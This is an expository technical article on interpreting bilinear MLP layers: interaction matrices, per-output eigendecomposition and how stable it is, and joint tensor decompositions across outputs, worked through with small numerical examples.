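# Reading a bilinear MLP one output at a time or all outputs together

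## What does a bilinear MLP compute, and what is there to decompose?

A bilinear MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a neural network layer whose outputs are quadratic functions of its inputs, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, MLP layers alternate with attention layers and hold roughly two thirds of the parameters. An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear activation function to each number separately, and the tools of linear algebra can't describe this step. A bilinear MLP has no activation function. Sharkey (2023) pointed out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that such a layer can be written using only linear operations and a single three-way array of numbers. For that reason, he proposed using bilinear layers in interpretability research, the study of how trained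 networks compute their outputs.

Because the array fully describes what the layer computes, a researcher can decompose it exactly from the weights alone. One way is to take each output separately and find the input directions that drive it. Another is to look for one set of components that all outputs share. The two methods can give different directions from the same weights, and therefore different features, where a feature is a direction or component that a researcher treats as a meaningful unit of the computation.

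### From the gated linear unit to the bilinear layer

An ordinary MLP multiplies the input vector x by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through an activation function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get the output. The gated linear unit, or GLU, which goes back to *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), has two matrices at the entrance, L and R. Both multiply x. One of the two results goes through an activation function σ, and the layer then multiplies the results together entry by entry, so that the activated branch acts as a gate on the other. With an output matrix D the whole layer is

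D(σ(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. When σ is the Swish function, z times the logistic sigmoid of z, the layer is a SwiGLU, a common choice in competitive language models. Leave σ out and the result is the bilinear MLP:

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).

Each entry of the product is a hidden unit. Hidden unit h multiplies l_h·x by r_h·x, where l_h and r_h are the h-th rows of L and R. The h-th column of D, d_h, gives that product's weight in each output. The layer is the sum over its hidden units, f(x) = Σ_h d_h (l_h·x)(r_h·x). It is called bilinear because it is linear in each of the two factors separately, but both factors receive the same x, so doubling the input quadruples the output. The same formula covers biases if a constant 1 is appended to the input.

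Removing the activation function worsens predictions only slightly in the transformers that researchers have tested. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained models that had the same size and used the same amount of computation to fill in missing stretches of text. The bilinear variant reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 1.648, against 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for plain ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared 6-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple short stories. The bilinear model had a loss of 1.337. The SwiGLU model had a loss of 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data, and 1.336 after the same training time. They also trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU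 layers, on 400 million more tokens while gradually making its activation function linear. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its activation function.

All of these models are small by present standards, and the results are mixed. In the convolutional networks of 2016, the GLU's perplexity was about 20 points lower than the bilinear layer's. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) describes bilinear MLPs as less common than gated or squared variants in modern language models. For now, bilinear MLPs are interesting mostly because they can be analysed so completely.

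### The interaction matrix of one output

Take a single output, number k. Its value is Σ_h D_kh (l_h·x)(r_h·x). A product of two dot products is also a matrix expression,

(l·x)(r·x) = xᵀ(l rᵀ)x,

where l rᵀ is the square matrix with l_i r_j in row i and column j. Adding up the hidden units with their weights gives one matrix for the output, M = Σ_h D_kh l_h r_hᵀ, and the output equals xᵀMx. The entry M_ij is the weight on the product x_i x_j.

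M carries more information than the output uses. Since x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same number, only the sum M_ij + M_ji matters, and how the weights divide that sum between the two entries has no effect. To remove the surplus, split M into a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. A number equal to its own negative is zero, so the antisymmetric part contributes nothing for any input. Symmetrisation means keeping only the symmetric part. The result,

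Q = ½(M + Mᵀ),

is the output's interaction matrix. Its diagonal entries are the weights on the squares x_i², and each off-diagonal entry is half the weight on a product of two different inputs.

Layer A is a small example with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Its first hidden unit has l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) and computes x₁x₂. Its second has l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1) and computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Output 1 is 8 times the first unit plus 3 times the second, and output 2 is the second unit. For output 1, the matrix M has rows (3, 5) and (3, −3). Its symmetric part Q has rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), and its antisymmetric part has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). At the input x = (1, 2), the hidden units are 2 and −3, so output 1 is 16 − 9 = 7. The interaction matrix Q gives the same value: 3·1 + 2·4·2 − 3·4 = 7. The antisymmetric part adds 2 − 2 = 0.

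An output can be any direction u in the layer's output space, not only one of the layer's coordinates. Researchers usually want to read the layer along such a direction, for instance the one that raises the score of one class in an image classifier. The interaction matrix for u is the sum of the coordinates' matrices weighted by the components of u, Q(u) = Σ_k u_k Q_k.

### One tensor, sliced by output or summed by hidden unit

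Stack the interaction matrices of all outputs and the result is a three-way array, the bilinear tensor B, with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs. Slicing it along the output index returns the interaction matrices one by one. But the weights also present the tensor in another form. Each hidden unit contributes the same symmetric matrix to every output, scaled by its entry in d_h, so

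B = Σ_h d_h ⊗ sym(l_h r_hᵀ).

Here sym(l rᵀ) is the symmetrised matrix ½(l rᵀ + r lᵀ), and ⊗ multiplies the whole matrix by each entry of the vector in turn, giving a three-way array. Arefin and colleagues call each such term an atom and treat several kinds of gated MLP as sums of atoms. In layer A, the first hidden unit contributes (8, 0) ⊗ the matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), and the other contributes (3, 1) ⊗ the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Adding the parts for output 1 gives back the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3).

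Reading a bilinear MLP one output at a time means analyzing its slices, usually through their eigenvectors. Each slice fully describes one output but doesn't show what that output has in common with the rest. Reading all outputs together means looking for a good way to write the MLP as a sum of terms. Each term spans all the outputs, but it may capture only a small part of what any one of them computes. The weights already provide one such sum, but there are others to consider.

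The tensor has far more entries than the layer has weights. Each MLP in the TinyStories model of Pearce and colleagues has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, which makes about 3.1 million weights. Its symmetrised tensor has 512 slices with 131,328 independent entries each, or about 67 million in all. The layer cannot produce most tensors of that size, because its tensor must be a sum of at most 2,048 terms, one for each hidden unit.

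### Equal tensors, equal functions

Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, even if their L, R and D differ. The later claims about uniqueness all depend on this fact.

The tensor determines the function because the outputs are computed from it, and the function also determines the tensor, which can be measured from the outputs. When the input is e_i, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, output k equals the diagonal entry Q_ii. When the input is e_i + e_j, subtracting the outputs for e_i and e_j alone leaves 2Q_ij. For output 1 of layer A, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 3, −3 and 8, so the off-diagonal entry is (8 − 3 + 3)/2 = 4, as found above from the weights. Mathematicians call this step polarisation, and it extends to polynomials of higher degree. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque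 and colleagues, 2026) bases a similarity score for networks on it. The score compares symmetrised tensors and reaches 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Comparing weight matrices directly can't give this result, because shuffling the hidden units changes the matrices but not the function.

Some weight changes are harmless in this way for every layer. We can reorder the hidden units, multiply l_h by a number and divide r_h by it, or swap l_h with r_h, and the layer still forms the same products. Other changes alter which products it forms. Layers A and B, shown below, have the same number of hidden units.

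| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | x₁x₂ | (3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂) |
| Hidden unit 2 | (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) | (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) |
| Output 1 | 8 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2 | unit 1 |
| Output 2 | unit 2 | unit 2 |
| Output 1's matrix before symmetrisation | rows (3, 5), (3, −3) | rows (3, 9), (−1, −3) |
| Output 1's matrix after symmetrisation | rows (3, 4), (4, −3) | rows (3, 4), (4, −3) |

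The two layers agree on every input, but only layer A has a unit for x₁x₂. Reordering, rescaling or swapping can't turn one layer into the other. They belong to a continuous family, because every linear combination of x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² factors into two real linear terms and so can serve as a hidden unit. Whether a larger layer has this freedom depends on its weights.

A further rewriting is always available at the price of more units. Since

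(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)²,

any product is a difference of two squares. A layer with L = R, which Arefin and colleagues call tied, has only squares for hidden units, and a tied layer of twice the width can reproduce any bilinear layer. So the number and kind of the parts depend on the form one allows them to take, even where the function is the same.

### Why it matters which parts the function fixes

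In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares studying a trained network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The engineer has to divide the program's memory into variables before any instruction makes sense. Likewise, the researcher has to divide a layer's activations, which are long vectors of numbers, into pieces they can understand independently.

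One way to divide the vectors is by the coordinates they come in. A basis of a space is a set of directions, as many as the space has dimensions, such that every vector can be written as a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way. The coefficients in that sum are the vector's coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when such coordinates are worth studying. If we apply an invertible matrix to the vectors that represent words, and its inverse to the weights that read them, every coordinate changes but the model behaves identically, so the old coordinates weren't special. An activation function prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately. The basis is then called privileged, which means that something in the architecture distinguishes its directions and encourages features to align with them, though Elhage and colleagues stress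 that features often don't.

A bilinear MLP in a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream, the running vector that all layers share. In theory the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a single entry of an interaction matrix means little by itself. The hidden layer is a less clear case. Its elementwise multiplication does single out coordinates, because mixing the entries of Lx with one another, and likewise those of Rx, produces cross terms that an output matrix generally cannot remove. But it constrains the weights less than an activation function would. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) shows that once Swish is applied to one branch, l_h and r_h can no longer be swapped or rescaled against each other. Layers A and B differ by more than these swaps and rescalings.

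This is why we want components that the function determines. Layer A suggests that the small network above computes x₁x₂ as an intermediate step, while layer B suggests that it doesn't, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can settle the question. An answer based on the hidden units describes how a person or training run implemented the function.

One could object that the training run is also a fact about the model. Training produced particular matrices L and R out of all the equivalent ones, and it may have been systematically biased towards some of them. Something similar happens in the residual stream, whose coordinates are less arbitrary in practice than theory suggests. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the optimisation algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. A similar bias in L and R could help a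 researcher find meaningful units, but it would have to be observed in trained models, because the algebra gives no reason to expect it.

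## How does the eigendecomposition of a single output work, and how unique is it?

The per-output eigendecomposition rewrites one output of a bilinear MLP as a weighted sum of squares, where each square measures the input along one direction. The directions are perpendicular, and for most interaction matrices only one set of perpendicular directions works. Layers A and B compute output 1 with different hidden units, but they have the same interaction matrix, so the method gives the same directions for both. But this uniqueness depends on how far apart the eigenvalues are, the requirement that the directions be perpendicular, the coordinates of the input, and which output a researcher chooses to study.

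### From an output direction to a sum of squares

Pearce and colleagues begin by choosing an output direction u and forming its interaction matrix Q. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of Q. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector v that Q only stretches, shrinks or reverses: Qv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because Q is symmetric, the spectral theorem guarantees that the eigenvalues are real numbers and that there is a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, one for each input dimension, with

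Q = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ.

Multiplying by x on both sides turns each v_i v_iᵀ into a square, so the output along u is

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)².

For output 1 of layer A, Q has rows (3, 4) and (4, −3). Multiplying Q by (2, 1) gives (10, 5), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5. Multiplying it by (1, −2) gives (−5, 10), so (1, −2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −5. Both vectors have length √5. After dividing them by that length, we get

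output 1 = 5((2x₁ + x₂)/√5)² − 5((x₁ − 2x₂)/√5)² = (2x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − 2x₂)².

At the input (1, 2) this is 16 − 9 = 7, the same value as before.

In the original coordinates, this output is 3x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 3x₂², and the middle term depends on both inputs. The new formula has no such cross term. Each square depends on the input along only one direction, so a researcher can compute each square's contribution separately and then add the contributions.

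The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because v and −v give the same square. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether that square raises or lowers the output. Pearce and colleagues compare the squared response to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The square is large when an input matches either the positive or the negative entries of v, and zero when it matches both equally. For example, if v = (1, −1)/√2, then (v·x)² = ½(x₁ − x₂)², which is ½ for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0 for (1, 1), because the two parts cancel.

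Researchers usually keep only the few terms with the largest |λ|. The sum of the k largest terms is the best approximation to Q among all matrices of rank k, where the rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues are numbered from the largest in magnitude down, and the error of an approximation K is the greatest distance between Kx and Qx for inputs x of length 1. If K is the sum of the first k terms, the worst input is v_{k+1} and the error is |λ_{k+1}|. Any other K of rank k sends so many directions to zero that at least one of them lies in the span of the first k + 1 eigenvectors. For an input of length 1 in that direction, Kx is zero but Qx has length at least |λ_{k+1}|, so the error can't be smaller.

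This argument treats all input directions alike, but a term with a large eigenvalue contributes little if real inputs rarely point along its eigenvector. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) therefore also ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution over a dataset. In their image classifier, this ranking favoured eigenvectors that resembled complete digits, although the top-ranked one often also had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

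### One hidden unit becomes two eigenvectors

The smallest interesting layer has one hidden unit, which computes x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½, so

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The unit multiplies x₁ by x₂, but the eigenvectors read off the sum and the difference of the two inputs. Neither term on its own behaves like the product:

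| Input (x₁, x₂) | ¼(x₁ + x₂)² | −¼(x₁ − x₂)² | Output x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, the product is a logical AND. When only one input is on, both squares are nonzero and the negative term cancels the positive one. Truncation works badly here because the eigenvalues have the same magnitude, so there is no reason to keep one term over the other. Keeping only the positive term gives ¼ instead of 0 at (1, 0).

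A similar formula holds for every hidden unit. The unit (l·x)(r·x) has the symmetrised matrix ½(l rᵀ + r lᵀ). Let l̂ and r̂ be l and r rescaled to length 1, and let c = l̂·r̂ be the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying the matrix by l̂ + r̂ gives ½|l||r|(1 + c) times l̂ + r̂, and multiplying it by l̂ − r̂ gives −½|l||r|(1 − c) times l̂ − r̂. Since |l||r|c is just l·r, the eigenvalues are

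(l·r + |l||r|)/2 and (l·r − |l||r|)/2,

and every other eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvectors bisect the angles between the lines along l and r. For l = (1, 0) and r = (3, 4), for example, l·r = 3 and |l||r| = 5, so the eigenvalues are 4 and −1, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2).

The size of l·r is never more than |l||r|, so a hidden unit has one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless l and r are parallel. If they are parallel, the unit is a multiple of a single square. When l and r are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal and opposite, as they are for x₁x₂. The first hidden unit in layer B has perpendicular vectors l = (3, −1) and r = (1, 3), and the formula gives it eigenvalues 5 and −5, the same as those already found for output 1.

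An output usually combines many hidden units, and the eigenvectors of the individual units are generally not eigenvectors of the sum. For example, output 1 of layer A is 8x₁x₂ plus 3(x₁² − x₂²). The eigenvectors of 8x₁x₂ are along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and those of 3(x₁² − x₂²) are along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum has eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2), which are not eigenvectors of either unit.

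### Equal and nearly equal eigenvalues

If all the eigenvalues of Q are different, Q determines every eigenvector up to its sign. If two are equal, it doesn't. The function x₁² + x₂² has eigenvalue 1 twice, and any two perpendicular directions of length 1 will do:

x₁² + x₂² = ((3x₁ + 4x₂)/5)² + ((4x₁ − 3x₂)/5)².

With two inputs and two positive eigenvalues, the inputs that produce a given positive output form an ellipse, and the eigenvectors lie along its axes. As the eigenvalues approach each other, the ellipse gets closer to a circle, which has no special axes, so tied eigenvalues do not determine unique eigenvectors. For eigenvalues of opposite signs, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape as a hyperbola or its higher-dimensional counterpart. That shape has definite axes even when the eigenvalues have the same magnitude,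 so ½ and −½ do not count as a tie.

Exact ties among nonzero eigenvalues are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties cause a similar problem. A small change in Q, for instance from a little more training, can turn the eigenvectors a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved for a single eigenvector, Q changes to Q̂, its eigenvector v changes to the corresponding eigenvector v̂, and the angle θ between v and v̂ satisfies

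sin θ ≤ 2‖Q̂ − Q‖ / gap.

Here ‖Q̂ − Q‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q̂ − Q, and the gap is the distance from v's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of Q. The classical theorem has no factor of 2, but its gap is the distance between eigenvalues of Q and eigenvalues of Q̂. The variant needs only the gaps between eigenvalues of Q, which a researcher can calculate from the weights.

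If Q has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the change adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries, then the gap is 1 and the bound on sin θ is 0.02. The eigenvectors actually turn by about 0.6 degrees, which makes sin θ about 0.01. If the first diagonal entry is 1.01 instead of 2, the gap is only 0.01, and the same change turns the eigenvectors by about 32 degrees. The bound is then 2, which is uninformative because a sine is never more than 1.

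The bound covers the worst change of a given size. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a tighter bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix. This tighter bound may suit random noise in the weights, but changes from further training depend on what the network has already learned, so there is less reason to expect them to be uncorrelated with Q.

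The space spanned by several eigenvectors can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors are not. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a group of neighbouring eigenvalues, where the only gap that matters is the one between the group and the remaining eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 5, 4.99 and 1, a small change to the matrix may rotate the top two eigenvectors freely within their plane, but the plane hardly moves. It would be a mistake to interpret those two eigenvectors separately, because the weights reliably determine the plane and the function on it, but not the individual eigenvectors.

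### Squares along directions that are not perpendicular

The spectral theorem gives a nearly unique answer only because it requires perpendicular directions. Without this requirement, any Q of rank two or more splits into squares in infinitely many ways, even if all its eigenvalues are different. The function 4x₁² + x₂² has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so its eigenvectors are unique up to sign. But it also equals

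½(2x₁ + x₂)² + ½(2x₁ − x₂)²,

which has no cross term between its two directions either. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) simply aren't perpendicular. For a product there is a whole family of such formulas. For every nonzero number t,

x₁x₂ = ¼(tx₁ + x₂/t)² − ¼(tx₁ − x₂/t)².

Only t = 1 and t = −1 give perpendicular directions. Changing t has the same effect as multiplying l by t and dividing r by t, which changes l + r and l − r but not the hidden unit's output. All of these formulas that use as few squares as possible have the same number of positive squares and the same number of negative squares. A rank-one matrix doesn't have this freedom, because λ(v·x)² determines v up to scale and sign.

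Eigenvectors are perpendicular, so they may not match the patterns a model detects. Suppose a model detects two patterns, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, and an output is (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)². The eigenvectors of this output lie along the sum w₁ + w₂ and the difference w₁ − w₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. A researcher who looked only at the eigenvectors would find neither pattern.

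In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues recognised this problem, noting that the method could split a feature among several eigenvectors, or that an eigenvector might make sense only together with others that tend to be active at the same time. In the later paper, they expect the difficulty to be worst when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest relaxing the requirement with sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at once. An eigendecomposition also has at most as many eigenvectors as the input has dimensions, so it can't give each feature a separate direction if an output depends on more features than that.

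There is also an argument for perpendicular directions. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, form Q for a chosen task and study an idealised training process that continuously reduces the squared difference between the entries of Q and those of a target matrix. They write both matrices as weighted sums of the same perpendicular components. If component i has current weight c_i and target weight s_i, training moves c_i towards s_i at a rate that depends only on that component. Setting one s_i to zero would then remove that component without disturbing the others, which would make perpendicular components natural units for editing a model.

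The derivation assumes that Q already consists of the target's components, which Nema and colleagues attribute to the small initial weights common in practice. It also follows only one matrix, whereas the outputs of a bilinear MLP all share the same L and R. Finally, the squared difference between matrices gives all input directions equal importance, which training on data generally doesn't. The argument gives a reason training might favour perpendicular components in a simple setting, but it doesn't establish that the eigenvectors of a trained language model are separate mechanisms.

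### The scale of the inputs

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product, which defines lengths and angles. The decomposition so far uses the ordinary dot product in the coordinates the layer happens to use. Taking the dot product in other coordinates can give different eigenvectors for the same function.

If we return to x₁x₂ and measure x₂ in units twice as large, so that x₂ = 2z₂, the function becomes 2x₁z₂. Its matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and its eigenvectors correspond to x₁ + z₂ and x₁ − z₂. In the original inputs, these are x₁ + x₂/2 and x₁ − x₂/2, whereas before the change of units they were x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The function's factors are still x₁ and x₂, because z₂ is a multiple of x₂.

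The eigendecomposition depends on the choice of input coordinates. Under an invertible change of coordinates x = Tz, the matrix Q becomes TᵀQT, and the new eigenvectors generally correspond to the old ones only if T preserves angles, as rotations and uniform rescalings do. A factor l·x, by contrast, becomes (Tᵀl)·z, which has the same value for every input. The eigenvalues can change in size, but the number of positive and negative ones stays the same. A gap between eigenvalues may therefore come from the coordinates. For example, 4x₁² + x₂² has eigenvalues 4 and 1, but setting z₁ = 2x₁ turns it into z₁² + x₂², where both eigenvalues are 1 and any two perpendicular directions can serve as eigenvectors.

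Layers with biases are a realistic example. They fit the bilinear formula if we append a constant 1 to the input vector, but a constant 10 works equally well if we divide the corresponding weights by 10. For a purely linear output x₁, the eigenvectors correspond to x₁ + 1 and x₁ − 1 with the constant 1, and to x₁ + 10 and x₁ − 10 with the constant 10, even though the function is the same.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the coordinates of a hidden layer in trained networks and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. In a small digit-recognition network, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical lists. The eigenvectors of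 interaction matrices depend on the same inner product as cosine similarity, though Cain didn't study them.

One response is to choose the inner product deliberately. Cain discusses whitening, a change of coordinates after which the inputs have an average squared component of 1 along every direction and no correlation between perpendicular directions. For a bilinear MLP, the average of (v_i·z)² would then be 1, so λ_i would be the average contribution of its term to the output. The drawback is that the eigenvectors would depend on a dataset as well as on the weights.

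Another response is that the network's architecture may make one inner product the natural choice. Many transformers contain a normalisation step that divides a vector by its length, and stretching one coordinate would change that length. In such a model the ordinary dot product isn't an arbitrary choice by the researcher, but this doesn't imply that the model's features are perpendicular under it. The choice of inner product also affects pictures of eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of their image classifiers after a linear embedding, then use the embedding weights to display them as images. These images need not be perpendicular, even though the eigenvectors are perpendicular in the embedded space.

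### The choice of output direction

Even after the coordinates are fixed, the eigenvectors depend on the output direction u, and no calculation on Q can determine which u to study. Multiplying u by a positive number only rescales the eigenvalues, and reversing it flips their signs, but turning it towards another output can change the eigenvectors completely. In layer A, they lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2) for output 1 and along (1, 0) and (0, 1) for output 2. For output 1 minus three times output 2, which is 8x₁x₂, they lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

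Decomposing the difference between two outputs is often better than decomposing a single output. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) note in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a short web summary of their method, that the method also works for such differences. The case for using differences is strong in classifiers because softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same quadratic function to every class's score changes each class's interaction matrix, and generally its eigenvectors, but not the probabilities. For a classifier with only the answers True and False, Pearce and colleagues therefore decomposed the True score minus the False score.

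The choice of output direction can matter a lot, as a language model in the workshop paper shows. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg first used the direction that raises the score of the word "swim", and the eigenvectors picked up grammatical patterns that would fit any verb. They then subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat", and one of the eigenvectors responded to sentences with aquatic animals as their subject. Q described its chosen output exactly in both cases, but subtracting the other verbs changed the question from why the model predicts "swim" to why it predicts "swim" rather than another verb.

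In a network with one bilinear layer, the class scores or word scores are natural choices of u. With several layers, an early layer's outputs feed later layers, and it is less clear which directions to read them along. The workshop paper's solution for networks made only of bilinear MLPs is to work backwards. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, which has its own eigenvectors, and so on down to the input. This method requires choosing only the final outputs, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. For a layer size of 300, as in the paper's image models, two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per class.

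For language models, Pearce and colleagues instead take their output directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to write each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The eigendecomposition of each Q still uses only the layer's weights. But the autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations on a dataset, so a different dataset or training run could produce different output directions and therefore different eigenvectors.

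## How can all outputs be decomposed together?

The weights of a trained bilinear MLP already give a joint decomposition, which writes the bilinear tensor B as a sum with one term for each hidden unit. Different weights can produce the same tensor, as layers A and B do, so other sums can also equal it. Methods for finding these sums from the tensor alone differ in what the outputs share and in how they restrict the components.

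Collecting the eigenvectors of every output also gives a sum of this kind. Pearce and colleagues take a complete set of output directions u_k, decompose the interaction matrix of each one, and write

B = Σ_k Σ_i λ_ki u_k⁺ ⊗ v_ki ⊗ v_ki.

Here v ⊗ v is the matrix vvᵀ. The vectors u_k⁺ come from the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of output directions and correct for overlap between those directions. The sum is exact, but the outputs share very few of its terms. If the output directions are the layer's own coordinates, each term contributes to only one output. A layer of the TinyStories model, with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, would have up to 262,144 squares, whereas its 2,048 hidden units can be written as at most 4,096. A joint decomposition is informative when it has few terms and each contributes to many outputs.

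### Squares that all outputs share

The CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of as few outer products as possible, and that number is the tensor's rank. The outer product a ⊗ b ⊗ c has a_k b_i c_j in position (k, i, j), so three vectors describe the whole term. Since the slices of B are symmetric, it is natural to use the same vector for both inputs:

B = Σ_h d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ l_h.

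This is the form of a tied layer, in which hidden unit h computes (l_h·x)². As Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, explain, a CP decomposition of a three-way tensor is also a joint factorisation of its slices. For a tied layer, the interaction matrix of output k is

Q_k = LᵀΔ_kL,

where the rows of L are the vectors l_h, and Δ_k is a diagonal matrix with row k of D on its diagonal. All outputs use the same squares and differ only in the weights on them. The vectors l_h need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than there are inputs.

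Psychometricians call this form INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling. In their work, each slice comes from one person's judgments of how similar items are. The model assumes that everyone perceives the same few dimensions but weights them differently.

Ouyang, Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery*, use the same form to work out which variables in a system influence which others. They stack one symmetric matrix for the undisturbed system and one for each experiment that intervenes on certain variables. In each term, the repeated vector describes how one variable depends on the others, and the remaining vector records which experiments did not intervene on that variable. A single matrix isn't enough, because a system in which x₁ drives x₂ can have the same covariances as one in which x₂ drives x₁. The way the matrices vary together provides the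 missing information, which is also why a joint decomposition of a bilinear layer can find directions that no single output determines.

Layer C is a small tied example. Its hidden units are (5x₁)² and (3x₁ + 4x₂)², so l₁ = (5, 0) and l₂ = (3, 4). Output 1 is their sum, and output 2 is the first minus the second. The interaction matrix Q₁ has rows (34, 12) and (12, 16), and Q₂ has rows (16, −12) and (−12, −16). Apart from a factor of 25, output 1 is the earlier example of two patterns 53 degrees apart. Its eigenvectors lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2), and those of output 2 lie along (3, −1) and (1, 3). None of these four directions matches either pattern.

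Every bilinear tensor has a decomposition into shared squares, but an untied layer may need more squares than it has hidden units. In layer A, both outputs are combinations of x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². Three squares are enough:

output 1 = −x₁² − 7x₂² + 4(x₁ + x₂)²,
output 2 = x₁² − x₂².

Two squares can't produce both outputs. If they could, we could solve for each square as a combination of the outputs. But every nonzero combination of these outputs is positive for some inputs and negative for others, while a square is never negative. Splitting each hidden unit of layer A into a difference of squares gives four squares, so this method doesn't always find the smallest number of squares.

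### Products as blocks of rank two

For an untied layer, it is more natural to keep l_h and r_h together in one component. Hidden unit h contributes d_h ⊗ sym(l_h r_hᵀ), an output vector multiplied by a symmetric matrix of rank at most two. Borsoi and colleagues list a generalisation of CP, the block-term decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of low-rank tensors. Each hidden unit's term is one such block, and all outputs share the blocks.

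Rank two alone does not guarantee that a block is a hidden unit. The function x₁² + x₂² has a matrix of rank two, but it isn't a product of two real linear terms. A block of rank two factors only if it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are λ and −μ, with eigenvectors v and w, then

λ(v·x)² − μ(w·x)² = ((√λ v + √μ w)·x)((√λ v − √μ w)·x),

and the two factors are l_h and r_h, up to their order and scale. For output 1 of layer A, this formula turns (2x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − 2x₂)² into (3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂), which is the first hidden unit of layer B.

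Arefin and colleagues prove that if a single output's interaction matrix has p positive and n negative eigenvalues, decomposing that output requires p + n squares but only max(p, n) products. Combining each positive eigenvector with a negative one gives one product per pair, and any remaining eigenvectors stay as squares, for max(p, n) terms in total. Fewer products can't work. A sum of m products contains at most m positive squares, and the output can't be positive on inputs where all of those squares are zero. If m is smaller than p, some of these inputs lie in the space where the output must be positive, which is a contradiction.

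Arefin and colleagues also checked the rule by fitting layers to quadratic functions of eight inputs. The error fell to the limit of numerical precision when a layer had the number of hidden units the rule requires, but with one fewer it stayed near the variance of the target, barely better than predicting a constant.

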